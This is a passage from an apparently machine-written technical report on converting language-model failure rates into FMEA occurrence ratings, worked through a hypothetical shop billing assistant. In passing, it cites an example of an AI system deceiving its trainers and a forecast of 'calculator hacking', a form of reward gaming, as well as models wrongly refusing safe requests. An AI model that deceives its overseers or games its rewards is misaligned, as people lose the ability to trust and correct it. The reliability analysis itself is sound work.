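Σ wₖ² · rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ + (Σ wₖrₖ² − F²)/N

With 5,000 graded responses of each kind from the old product and 500 sorted requests from the reference service, the reweighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Grading the service's own responses to those 500 requests would give a standard error of 1.6 points. Reweighting is more precise here, but the direct estimate doesn't assume that the old rates still hold. A team that can grade the pilot responses should do so and compare the two estimates.

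### How people use different products

Studies of real conversations show large differences in what people ask for. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health made up 17.3% of the conversations in Brazil and 10.1% in India. Money and online earning made up 17.7% in India but only 3.3% in Nigeria, so applying the Indian share to a Nigerian product would give an estimate about five times too high. In Pakistan, the largest single topic was translation between Urdu and English, at 7.2%.

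The participants were people who do paid tasks online, and many were students. Work accounted for 18.5% of the Indian conversations, compared with the 27% OpenAI had reported for ChatGPT worldwide. The study's shares describe its sample, not each country's population.

The mix of requests also changes with the day of the week and the time of year. Anthropic (2026) found in its June Economic Index report that personal use of Claude's chat and Cowork products rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. If the model failed on 4% of personal requests and 2% of others, that shift would raise the overall failure rate only from 2.7% to 3.0%. A change in the mix matters much more when the failure rates differ widely. On 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. If they normally made up 0.5%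 of traffic and the model got 30% of them wrong, an eightfold rise would add about 1 percentage point to the overall failure rate.

A new interface can have a similar effect. In a trial described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), people who used an engaging voice mode and could choose their own topics made more small talk and asked fewer factual questions. Adding such a voice mode to a product could lower its overall failure rate without making the model more accurate.

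Traffic shares also go out of date. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai traffic in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. Individual users also change what they ask for. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) increasingly used ChatGPT for health and mental health over time. Among 449 of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's users, the share of conversations mainly about expressing feelings or thoughts rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points between their first three and last three active months.

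An analyst planning a general-purpose chatbot for similar users can use these studies for rough shares of broad subjects such as health, translation and programming. The weekly and seasonal patterns can also help the analyst decide when to sample. But the studies don't report the share of questions about obscure facts. OpenAI's category for information seeking, for example, covers both medical symptoms and celebrity trivia, which probably have quite different failure rates.

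None of these shares suit the billing assistant. The shop would do better to sort a few hundred of its old customer emails, though people may ask a chatbot things they wouldn't put in an email.

### What reweighting cannot repair

Changing the product can change the failure rate within each kind of request. A new system prompt, for example, can make a model more or less willing to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests under system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly or refusing harmful requests. From the share of unsafe requests that a model refused, H, and the share of safe ones, FA, they calculated

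d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes about 1.96. Discriminability, d′, is higher when the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones more cleanly. The criterion, c, is lower when the model refuses more readily, whether or not the request is safe.

The average criterion fell from 0.55 with prompts that favoured answering to 0.30 with prompts that favoured refusing, and it fell for all 13 models. Discriminability changed by a smaller amount, and less consistently. For a model with a typical d′ of 2.37, the drop in the criterion would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and wrongful refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

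Part of an old measurement may therefore carry over to a new system prompt. A team could keep the old d′, measure how often the model refuses safe requests (FA) under the new prompt, and estimate how often it refuses unsafe ones (H) from z(H) = z(FA) + d′. This forecast would be rough. Each test prompt stressed a single priority, whereas real system prompts combine many, and the three leading commercial models received only 28 to 30 requests each. A human rater agreed with the automatic labels on only 69% of 105 responses. Some system prompts also have much larger effects. The one in Anthropic's chat service cut Claude Fable 5.1's harmful responses by about 90%.

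Changing the document store can raise the failure rate even if customers ask the same questions. Suppose the billing assistant gives a wrong answer 0.1% of the time when its search finds the right policy and 8% of the time when it finds nothing. If the search succeeds for 98% of questions, the failure rate is 0.26%. If the shop adds thousands of supplier documents and the search then succeeds for only 90%, the rate rises to 0.89%. Reweighting by type of question would not account for this, but the team could treat "no document found" as a separate kind of request and reweight by that.

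This works only if the team can recognise a failed search. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current, so the log would record a successful search. The documents themselves also seem to affect the hallucination rate, which was higher on Vectara's longer articles. Vectara's test left out the search step, so it covers only part of the effect a new document store could have.

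Giving a model tools can raise or lower the rate. Web browsing cut o3's errors in biographies by about three quarters but slightly increased o4-mini's errors on general concepts, so no single adjustment for web search would fit both results.

Conversation length can differ between products even when people want the same thing. Anthropic found that a typical session that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code. If each response has an independent 1% chance of failing, about 12% of 13-response conversations will contain a failure, compared with 1% of single-response sessions.

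The rate per response may also change as a conversation goes on. Pan and colleagues cite a study in which abrupt shifts in meaning made models much more likely to contradict themselves, but the questioners were deliberately pressuring the models. Simulating extra turns of ordinary ChatGPT conversations did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts. Because there is little evidence either way, a team should calculate separate rates for early and late responses before using a rate from a product with shorter conversations.

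### The same model from different providers

Anyone can host an open-weight model, so a team may be able to choose between many providers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 providers offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. Providers of the same model differed in speed, error messages and maximum input length. A limit that is too short could cut off the policy document the billing assistant needs.

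Some providers don't serve the model they advertise. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color". He used OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, to test 96 endpoints, each one provider's service for one model. The answers matched the advertised model at 92 endpoints. Of the other four, one served Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick, and another behaved like the advertised model with its reasoning turned off. Parikh could not explain the remaining two.

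Even among the 92 matches, 18 endpoints gave a significantly different mix of answers from other providers of the same model. Reasoning settings were one cause. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned on almost every request, three never did, and one did on 38% of requests. The questions were trivial, so the differences in answers don't show which provider makes more mistakes.

The clearest measured difference in failures comes from tool calls, the structured commands with which a model asks other software to do something. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* compares Kimi K2 on its developer's own service with the same model on vLLM, using about 4,000 test requests in each case:

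| Where the model ran | Tool calls attempted | Invalid calls | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI's official service | 1,286 | 0 | 0% |
| vLLM, before repairs | 248 | 30 | 12% |
| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 318 | 24% |

Before the repairs, the model failed mainly by not attempting most of the tool calls. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued in plain text. The repairs fixed this, but the model still sometimes called a tool from earlier in the conversation that was no longer available. Moonshot's service blocks such calls by restricting which tokens the model can generate. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) should therefore list missing and invalid calls separately, because a repair can reduce one and expose more of the other.

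In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot says it found widespread differences between its own service and other providers' versions of its Kimi models. Moonshot competes with those providers to sell access, and it gives no failure rate for any of them. But an older paper, *How Many Parameters Does it Take to Change a Light Bulb?* (2024), also reports a difference between providers. A Llama 3 model scored 39.34 on a set of conversational games through one provider and 35.20 through another.

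A team that uses a rate measured elsewhere for an open-weight model should find out which provider and settings produced it. If the team uses a routing service, it should set the service to use the same provider for the test and the live product. Parikh's whole audit cost $7.20, so checking the model's identity is cheap, but the team would still need to grade responses to its own customers' questions.

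### Whether an old rate still counts as evidence

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The envelope covers the intended users, expected inputs, tools and conditions under which the claim should hold. For the billing assistant, a complete claim might be that fewer than 0.4% of responses to retail customers' English questions contradict the shop's policies. The claim would name the model, system prompt and document collection, and its evidence would be 10,000 randomly chosen responses from June.

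Pan and colleagues consider the evidence "valid only while those conditions remain materially unchanged". When a team changes the prompt, model, documents or tools, it should record the change and retest whatever the change affects. The changes described above support this rule, since several of them altered failure rates severalfold. However, Pan and colleagues argue from engineering principles and don't measure how quickly a language model's failure rate goes out of date. Teams also have to judge which changes are material. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt, for example, probably doesn't require testing another 10,000 responses.

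A team that applied the rule strictly to borrowed figures could not rate a new product, because the product has no history. Teams often carry out an FMEA before release, when changes are cheapest. Carlson advises considering the field history of similar items, which assumes that some evidence transfers. Without that evidence, the team would have to guess, and its guess would also lack an envelope.

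A borrowed rate can also be accurate enough to rank failures by how often they occur. In the main direct test of transfer, the WildChat estimates of ChatGPT's live rates were off by an average factor of 2.44. Suppose the shop borrows rates of 3 per 1,000 for wrong deadlines and 5 per million for abusive messages. The first rate is 600 times the second, so errors of that size would not change their order. But they could easily reverse the order of two failures with rates of 3 and 5 per 1,000. Individual errors can also be much larger than the average. For example, a change to one tool might multiply one failure's rate by ten without affecting the others.

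Pan and colleagues have the better argument when a team wants to claim that a product is safe enough to release. A rate from another product is still better than none for deciding what to test first, provided the FMEA records the rate's source and how the two products differ.

The team can then combine the borrowed rate with its pilot results by treating the borrowed rate as a small number of extra responses. Suppose the borrowed rate is 2% and the team counts it as 100 responses with 2 failures, which corresponds to a 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 5.5%. If the pilot finds 12 failures in 300 responses, the combined estimate is (2 + 12)/(100 + 300), or 3.5%, compared with 4% from the pilot alone. If the new product also has a different provider and system prompt, the team might count the borrowed rate as only 20 responses, which would make the combined estimate about 3.9%.

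## Turning an estimated rate into an occurrence rating

A team turns a failure rate into an occurrence rating by looking up the rate on a scale. Published scales disagree, so a 5% failure rate can be a 7 on one scale and a 9 on another. The rating also depends on whether the team counts failures per response, per customer or per day, and on whether it rates the whole failure mode or one of its causes.

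### Published occurrence scales

The table compares three scales. Johnson reproduces the oldest in *FMECA* and credits it to the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG). The second, from the quick-reference guide *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, uses failures per thousand vehicles or items over the design life. The third is the radiotherapy scale that Mercolli and colleagues used for medical AI. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) prints it in full.

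| Rating | Older automotive scale | Per-thousand automotive scale | Radiotherapy scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 2 | 100 or more (1 in 10) | over 5% |
| 9 | 1 in 3 | 50 (1 in 20) | under 5% |
| 8 | 1 in 8 | 20 (1 in 50) | under 2% |
| 7 | 1 in 20 | 10 (1 in 100) | under 1% |
| 6 | 1 in 80 | 5 (1 in 200) | under 0.5% |
| 5 | 1 in 400 | 2 (1 in 500) | under 0.2% |
| 4 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 (1 in 1,000) | 0.1% |
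| 3 | 1 in 15,000 | 0.5 (1 in 2,000) | 0.05% |
| 2 | 1 in 150,000 | 0.1 (1 in 10,000) | 0.02% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,500,000 | 0.01 or less (1 in 100,000) | 0.01% |

A failure rate of about 1 in 20 responses is a 7 on the older automotive scale and a 9 on the per-thousand scale. For rarer failures, the older scale can give the higher rating. A rate of 1 in 2,000 is a 4 on the older scale and a 3 on the other two. It is a 5 in Carlson's Accendo Reliability article, which uses AIAG's 2008 manual. An occurrence rating therefore means little unless the scale is named on the worksheet. When a rate falls between two ratings, Carlson recommends using the higher one, and the examples below do the same.

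Carlson also predicted that future standards would drop the failure rates, because teams read too much into them. In 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that rates occurrence by the strength of the controls that prevent the failure. According to Quality Digest (2020), a control that relies on workers following instructions cannot receive a rating below 2 in the handbook's table for manufacturing processes. A rating of 1 requires that the cause be physically unable to produce the failure. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another automotive standard, has since adopted content from the handbook. However, AIAG and VDA's *English Translation Errata Sheet* (2020) allows a team to lower a design's occurrence rating based on test results from product validation.

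Telling the billing assistant in its system prompt not to guess refund deadlines is like instructing a worker, while code that stops the model from answering when the search finds nothing is more like a guard on a machine. If the code works, an empty search can no longer lead to an invented deadline, so that cause could receive an occurrence rating of 1.

This approach is useful for a new product with no failure history, but it can give a very inaccurate rating for a language model because nobody can tell from reading a system prompt how often the model will obey it. Quality Digest gives a drilling process that relies on worker vigilance a rating of about 8. A team that treated its system prompt the same way would enter an 8 even if the model ignored the prompt only once in 10,000 responses.

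Proposals for AI systems are less specific. Ranjith (2026), in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, recommends basing occurrence on validation data, real-world performance and how often the relevant situation arises. The ratings run from 1–3 for rare failures to 10 for almost certain ones, but Ranjith doesn't give rates for them. One example is a model with 94% accuracy. Its failure rate of about 6% would be an 8 on the older automotive scale and a 10 on the other two. In another example, accuracy falls from 94% to 87% in six months. The failure rate more than doubles, but the rating stays the same on any scale where it was already a 10.

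Other proposals don't use rates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) illustrates the method with an AI system that deceives the people training it, and gives the occurrence as "Low but non-zero". *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of attacks on a healthcare system, bases likelihood on the attacker's capability, including how much the attacker must know about the system's procedures. This measures how hard an attack is, but not how many people will try it.

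### Converting between units

A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a vehicle's design life, so the team should write its unit of exposure next to the rating.

Take the 1.47% of sentences in model-written clinical notes that clinicians marked as hallucinated. If errors are independent, the share of 25-sentence notes with at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁵ ≈ 31%

On the older automotive scale, the rating is 7 per sentence but 9 per note.

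The share of flawed notes is smaller if errors cluster. Whether or not they do, 25 sentences contain an average of 25 × 0.0147 = 0.37 errors, and therefore

share of notes with an error = 0.37 / average number of errors in a flawed note

| Average errors in a flawed note | Notes with an error | Rating per note, older scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (independent errors) | 31% | 9 |
| 3 | 12% | 8 |
| 10 | 3.7% | 7 |
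| 25 (every sentence wrong) | 1.5% | 7 |

A hospital can estimate this average by counting the errors in the flawed notes its clinicians have already found.

Converting the rate to calendar time can make an even bigger difference. A failure in 1 of every 1,500,000 responses gets the lowest rating on the older scale, but at a million responses a day it happens about 240 times a year. A carmaker that sold 300,000 vehicles would probably never see a failure with the same rate per vehicle.

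Some scales mix the two units. Anderson (2001) reproduces one in which a rating of 8 stands for either 1 in 20 events or once a week. These two rates are equal only if there are about three events a day. On that scale, the chatbot failure would be a 4 by its rate per event and at least a 9 by how often it happens over time.

A rate per response is enough to rank one product's failure modes if they all apply to the same responses. But a team deciding whether it can tolerate a severe failure also needs the expected number per year, because a reassuring occurrence rating of 1 could mean one injury a year or hundreds.

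### What counts as a cause

Most FMEA standards ask for the occurrence of a cause, but a team could understand that in three ways. Suppose the assistant's search finds no policy document for 2% of questions, and the model then gives a wrong deadline 8% of the time:

| What the rate measures | Rate | Rating, per-thousand scale |
|---|---|---|
| How often the search finds nothing | 2% | 8 |
| How often the model is wrong when the search finds nothing | 8% | 10 |
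| How often both happen | 0.16% | 5 |

Carlson's definition calls for the last of these, because it covers the failure and its cause together.

For a language-model product, a useful cause is a condition that appears in the logs and that someone can change, such as an empty search, an outdated policy document, or a conversation that exceeds the model's input limit. "The model hallucinated" only restates the failure. "Training rewarded guessing" may well be true, but the shop can't see it in its logs or fix it, so it belongs in the FMEA of the company that trained the model.

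The team can test a suspected cause by removing it and replaying the failed conversations. If the model reliably gives the right deadline once it has the policy document, the empty search probably caused the error. Each conversation needs several replays because responses vary. In some failures, the model had the right document but misread it. The worksheet can list "model misreads the policy" as a separate cause, along with the model version.

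Dividing a failure mode into causes lowers the ratings. A failure rate of 0.25% gets a 6 on the per-thousand scale. If five causes contribute equally, each has a rate of 0.05% and gets a 3. The worksheet should also show the rate for the whole failure mode, because five ratings of 3 could make a common failure look rare.

Working with rates also helps a team notice when its ratings contradict each other. Mercolli and colleagues gave three causes of a faulty AI prediction occurrence ratings of 1, 3 and 2. On the radiotherapy scale, the corresponding rates add up to about 0.08%. In the same table, they rated faulty AI output as a cause of misinterpretation by doctors at 6, or 0.2% to 0.5%. Faulty outputs can't mislead doctors more often than they occur, so at least one of these ratings must be wrong unless most faulty outputs have a cause that the table leaves out.

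### A worked case: the billing assistant

The shop's first worksheet gave the wrong refund deadline an occurrence of 4, which was a guess. After three months of service and 600,000 responses, the team can replace it with a measured rating:

1. Define the entry. The failure is a refund deadline that the shop's policy doesn't allow, and the cause is an empty search that the model answers anyway. The team counts failures per response, with the product's filters on.
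2. Sample the log. The team draws 100,000 responses at random from the three months.
3. Correct the grader's mistakes and calculate an interval. People check every response that the grader flags and a sample of the rest, as described earlier. This gives a rate of about 0.25%, with an interval of 0.21% to 0.35%.
4. Separate the causes. The log shows whether each search returned a document. About 60% of the failures followed an empty search, so the rate for this cause is 0.15%, with an interval of roughly 0.12% to 0.21%. This assumes that the failures the grader missed have the same mix of causes as the ones people found.
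5. Convert the unit if necessary. If a typical customer receives six responses a year and failures are independent, 1 − (1 − 0.0015)⁶ or about 0.9% of customers will get a wrong deadline from this cause each year.
6. Look up the rating.

| Rate for the empty-search cause | Older automotive scale | Per-thousand scale | Radiotherapy scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% of responses (lower limit) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
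| 0.15% of responses (best estimate) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.21% of responses (upper limit) | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9% of customers a year (best estimate) | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The best estimate per response gives an occurrence rating of 5 on all three scales, one higher than the guess. With the severity of 6 and detection rating of 8 unchanged, the product of the three ratings rises from 192 to 240. From the measurement, the shop also learns that this cause produced about 900 wrong deadlines in three months, or ten a day, which it couldn't learn from a rating.

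### Forecast errors and upper limits

Before release, the shop would have had only a forecast, and most of OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT were off by a factor of up to 2 to 5. The table shows what such errors would do to a forecast of 0.15%:

| True rate compared with the forecast | True rate | Older automotive scale | Per-thousand scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.03% | 4 | 3 |
| Half | 0.075% | 5 | 4 |
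| The same | 0.15% | 5 | 5 |
| Twice | 0.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Five times | 0.75% | 6 | 7 |

A twofold error in the estimated rate moves the rating by one step on the per-thousand scale, and a fivefold error moves it by two. The older scale is less sensitive because each step in this range multiplies the rate by about five.

At the bottom of both automotive scales, one step can represent a tenfold change in the rate, so a large error in the estimate may change the rating only slightly. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, but the resulting rating was only one step too low on either scale. The forecast for fabricated facts was off by a factor of only 2.5, and its rating was also one step too low.

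The team can rate either the best estimate or the upper limit, depending on what the rating is for. The best estimate usually gives the most accurate ranking of failure modes by how often they occur. The upper limit protects the team from underestimating a dangerous failure, but it also raises the rating of anything the team has hardly tested. Suppose one failure occurs 100 times in 100,000 responses, and the team has checked only 300 responses for another and found no cases. On the per-thousand scale, the first is a 4 by its best estimate and a 5 by its upper limit. The second is a 1 if the team takes its best estimate to be zero, but a 7 by its upper limit of 1%.

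A best estimate of zero is a bad basis for a rating, because three clean responses would give the same 1 as three million. By the 3/n rule, a team needs about 30,000 responses without a failure to support a 1 on the radiotherapy scale, 300,000 on the per-thousand scale and 4.5 million on the older one. Under the 2019 handbook's definition, no clean sample is large enough, because a sample can't show that the failure is impossible.

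A reasonable compromise is to rate the best estimate and record the rating for the upper limit beside it. The team can use the upper limit's rating for failures with a severity of 9 or 10 and for any failure that hasn't appeared in testing. A team that writes its own scale could make each step a factor of at least three, since pre-release estimates are rarely more precise than that.

### How published analyses scored occurrence

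Few published analyses of AI systems start from a measured rate. In *Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology*, Faught, Klages and colleagues asked six medical physicists to list what could go wrong if a language model advised their group on policies and guidelines. The physicists then independently scored every failure mode for occurrence, severity and detection, and the researchers averaged the scores, so the occurrence ratings were based on the physicists' judgement.

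The six physicists often disagreed about which failure modes to include. Of the 22 they identified, only one, the model's limited ability to handle updated policies, was named by all six. Half were each named by only one physicist. The published summary doesn't show how far their occurrence scores differed.

Faught and colleagues also had a language model do its own analysis. Six of its ten failure modes matched ones the physicists had listed, and for these the products of the three ratings differed by a root mean square of 66 points on a scale up to 1,000. This comparison can't show whether either set of scores was right, because nobody counted how often the failures happened.

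Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, came closer to counting failures. At Geneva University Hospitals, eight experts drew up a final list of 14 failure modes, with five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. Reviewers then independently marked failures in 36 discharge summaries written by a language model. By the second round, their agreement was moderate to substantial on which failures were present and good on severity and detectability.

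Bednarczyk and colleagues did not report agreement on occurrence. The marked failures could be counted, but it isn't clear from the paper's abstract whether the occurrence scores were based on a count. A count from only 36 summaries would also be imprecise. A failure that appeared in none of them could still have a true rate as high as 8%, which is an 8 on the older automotive scale. The uncertainty is even larger because the summaries describe only four patients.

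Mercolli and colleagues used judgement to choose occurrence ratings for a hypothetical workflow, and reported no test of agreement. They rated a non-robust model 3, which corresponds to a failure rate of 0.05% on the scale they used. If the model instead failed 6% of the time, as in Ranjith's example, the rating would be 10 and the product would rise from 240 to 800. In an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), they acknowledged that assessments based on data are preferable.

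Expert judgement is also normal outside AI. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* describes how nine experts produced the worked example for the radiotherapy scale by each estimating the ratings from experience, then discussing and pooling them as a group. *A Tool for Ensuring Consistent Occurrence Ranking in FMEAs* (Itabashi-Campbell, 2008) reports that in the car industry, ratings by "feel" often varied widely when a part was new and had no field data. Every language-model product also starts without field data.

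Averaging ratings doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Suggested Evaluation Criteria for Severity (S)*, a set of rating tables that also covers occurrence, recommends averaging small disagreements, such as a 2 and a 6 into a 4. On the older automotive scale, those ratings stand for rates of 1 in 150,000 and 1 in 80. Their average is about 0.63%, which is a 6. Carlson advises against averaging and would ask the team members to explain their reasons. Having them estimate rates first would help keep the discussion on how often the failure happens rather than on the scale.

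A team can also check its judgements against later data. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, did this at a German hospital, where staff submitted 304 incident reports in about 15 months. For each of 23 failure modes, a sequential test compared the number of reports with the number implied by the experts' rating. The test raised one rating and could not disprove the other 22. This is weak support for the experts' ratings, because 12 of the failure modes had no reports. Kornek and colleagues never lowered a rating, because failures might have gone unreported.

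The shop could apply a similar test to its sampled logs, where under-reporting is not a problem. Suppose the current rating implies a failure rate of r₀ and the next one up implies r₁. After checking n responses and finding k failures, the team raises the rating if

k · ln(r₁/r₀) − n(r₁ − r₀) > 2.2

The threshold of 2.2 is ln(0.9/0.1), which allows a 10% risk of each kind of error, as in the hospital's test. On the per-thousand scale, a rating of 5 means 2 failures per thousand and a rating of 6 means 5. Six failures in the first 1,000 responses would raise the rating from 5 to 6, but five would not.

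### The objection to multiplying ratings

The product of severity, occurrence and detection is called the risk priority number (RPN), and many engineers consider it meaningless. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) made the objection well known. According to Quality Digest, multiplication assumes that the distances between values are defined, but ratings only rank failures. Raising the occurrence rating from 4 to 8 doubles the RPN, while the failure rate becomes 20 times as high on the per-thousand scale and 250 times as high on the older one.

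The choice of scale can even reverse the order of two failures:

| | Failure rate | Severity × detection | RPN, older automotive scale | RPN, per-thousand scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 5% | 5 × 6 = 30 | 7 × 30 = 210 | 9 × 30 = 270 |
| Failure B | 0.3% | 8 × 5 = 40 | 6 × 40 = 240 | 6 × 40 = 240 |

The team would fix failure B first under one scale and failure A first under the other, even though the product and the evidence are the same.

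Very different failures can also have the same RPN. In an example from Quality Digest, a failure that can kill a customer (severity 10, occurrence 8, detection 3) and a minor annoyance that nobody catches before delivery (severity 3, occurrence 8, detection 10) both have an RPN of 240.

Emert and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still use the RPN for a limited purpose. They compared three ways of checking proton therapy treatments by having experts score the same 44 failure modes with and without each check, then adding up the RPNs. Checking machine log files reduced the total by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7% and an independent calculation by 8.5%. They argue that this use is defensible if the experts apply one scale consistently, all comparisons start from the same baseline, and nobody reads the result as a probability or relies on the ranking of individual failures.

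A common baseline makes the percentages less arbitrary, but they still depend on the scale. If a new filter cuts a failure rate by 90%, from 5% to 0.5%, the RPN falls by 14% on the older automotive scale (where the occurrence rating drops from 7 to 6) and by 33% on the per-thousand scale (where it drops from 9 to 6). A large gap, such as the one between 40.3% and 8.5%, may well remain on a different scale, but the order of the top two methods is less certain.

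The car industry's main response was to replace the RPN, which multiplies the three ratings, with an "action priority". VDA QMC's *White Paper FMEA* (2023) lists this among the changes in the joint handbook. The team looks up its three ratings in a table, which gives a priority of high, medium or low. Severity has the most weight, followed by occurrence and then detection. As a result, a good detection control may not lower the priority. In Quality Digest's drilling example, an electrical check stopped the drill whenever a part was out of place, and the mounting errors disappeared, but the priority stayed high because the occurrence rating was still 8.

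Another option is to use only operations that depend on the order of the ratings. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) scores medical responses for several kinds of risky language and takes the highest severity as the overall score, because a maximum is valid for ordinal ratings. It separately counts how many kinds of risk were present. This method combines several severity scores but doesn't help weigh severity against occurrence.

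Fixed RPN thresholds are harder to defend than rankings. Faught and colleagues report that 14 of their 22 failure modes reached 125, a cutoff they attribute to the radiotherapy guidance. According to the per-thousand guide, however, no RPN by itself makes action mandatory or excuses a team from it. The guide's position seems sounder, since a change of scale could move a failure across the 125 cutoff.

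A team that has measured its failure rates can avoid much of the problem by multiplying the rates themselves. Suppose 80% of the 900 wrong deadlines go uncorrected, and each uncorrected one costs a customer $40 on average. The loss is 900 × 0.8 × $40 = $28,800 a quarter, or about $40,000 at the upper limit of the failure rate. The shop can compare those figures with the cost of a better search tool. This doesn't work for every failure, because few teams would want to put a price on an injury or a suicide. For those, the team can keep the measured rate and the severity in separate columns of the worksheet, without combining them.
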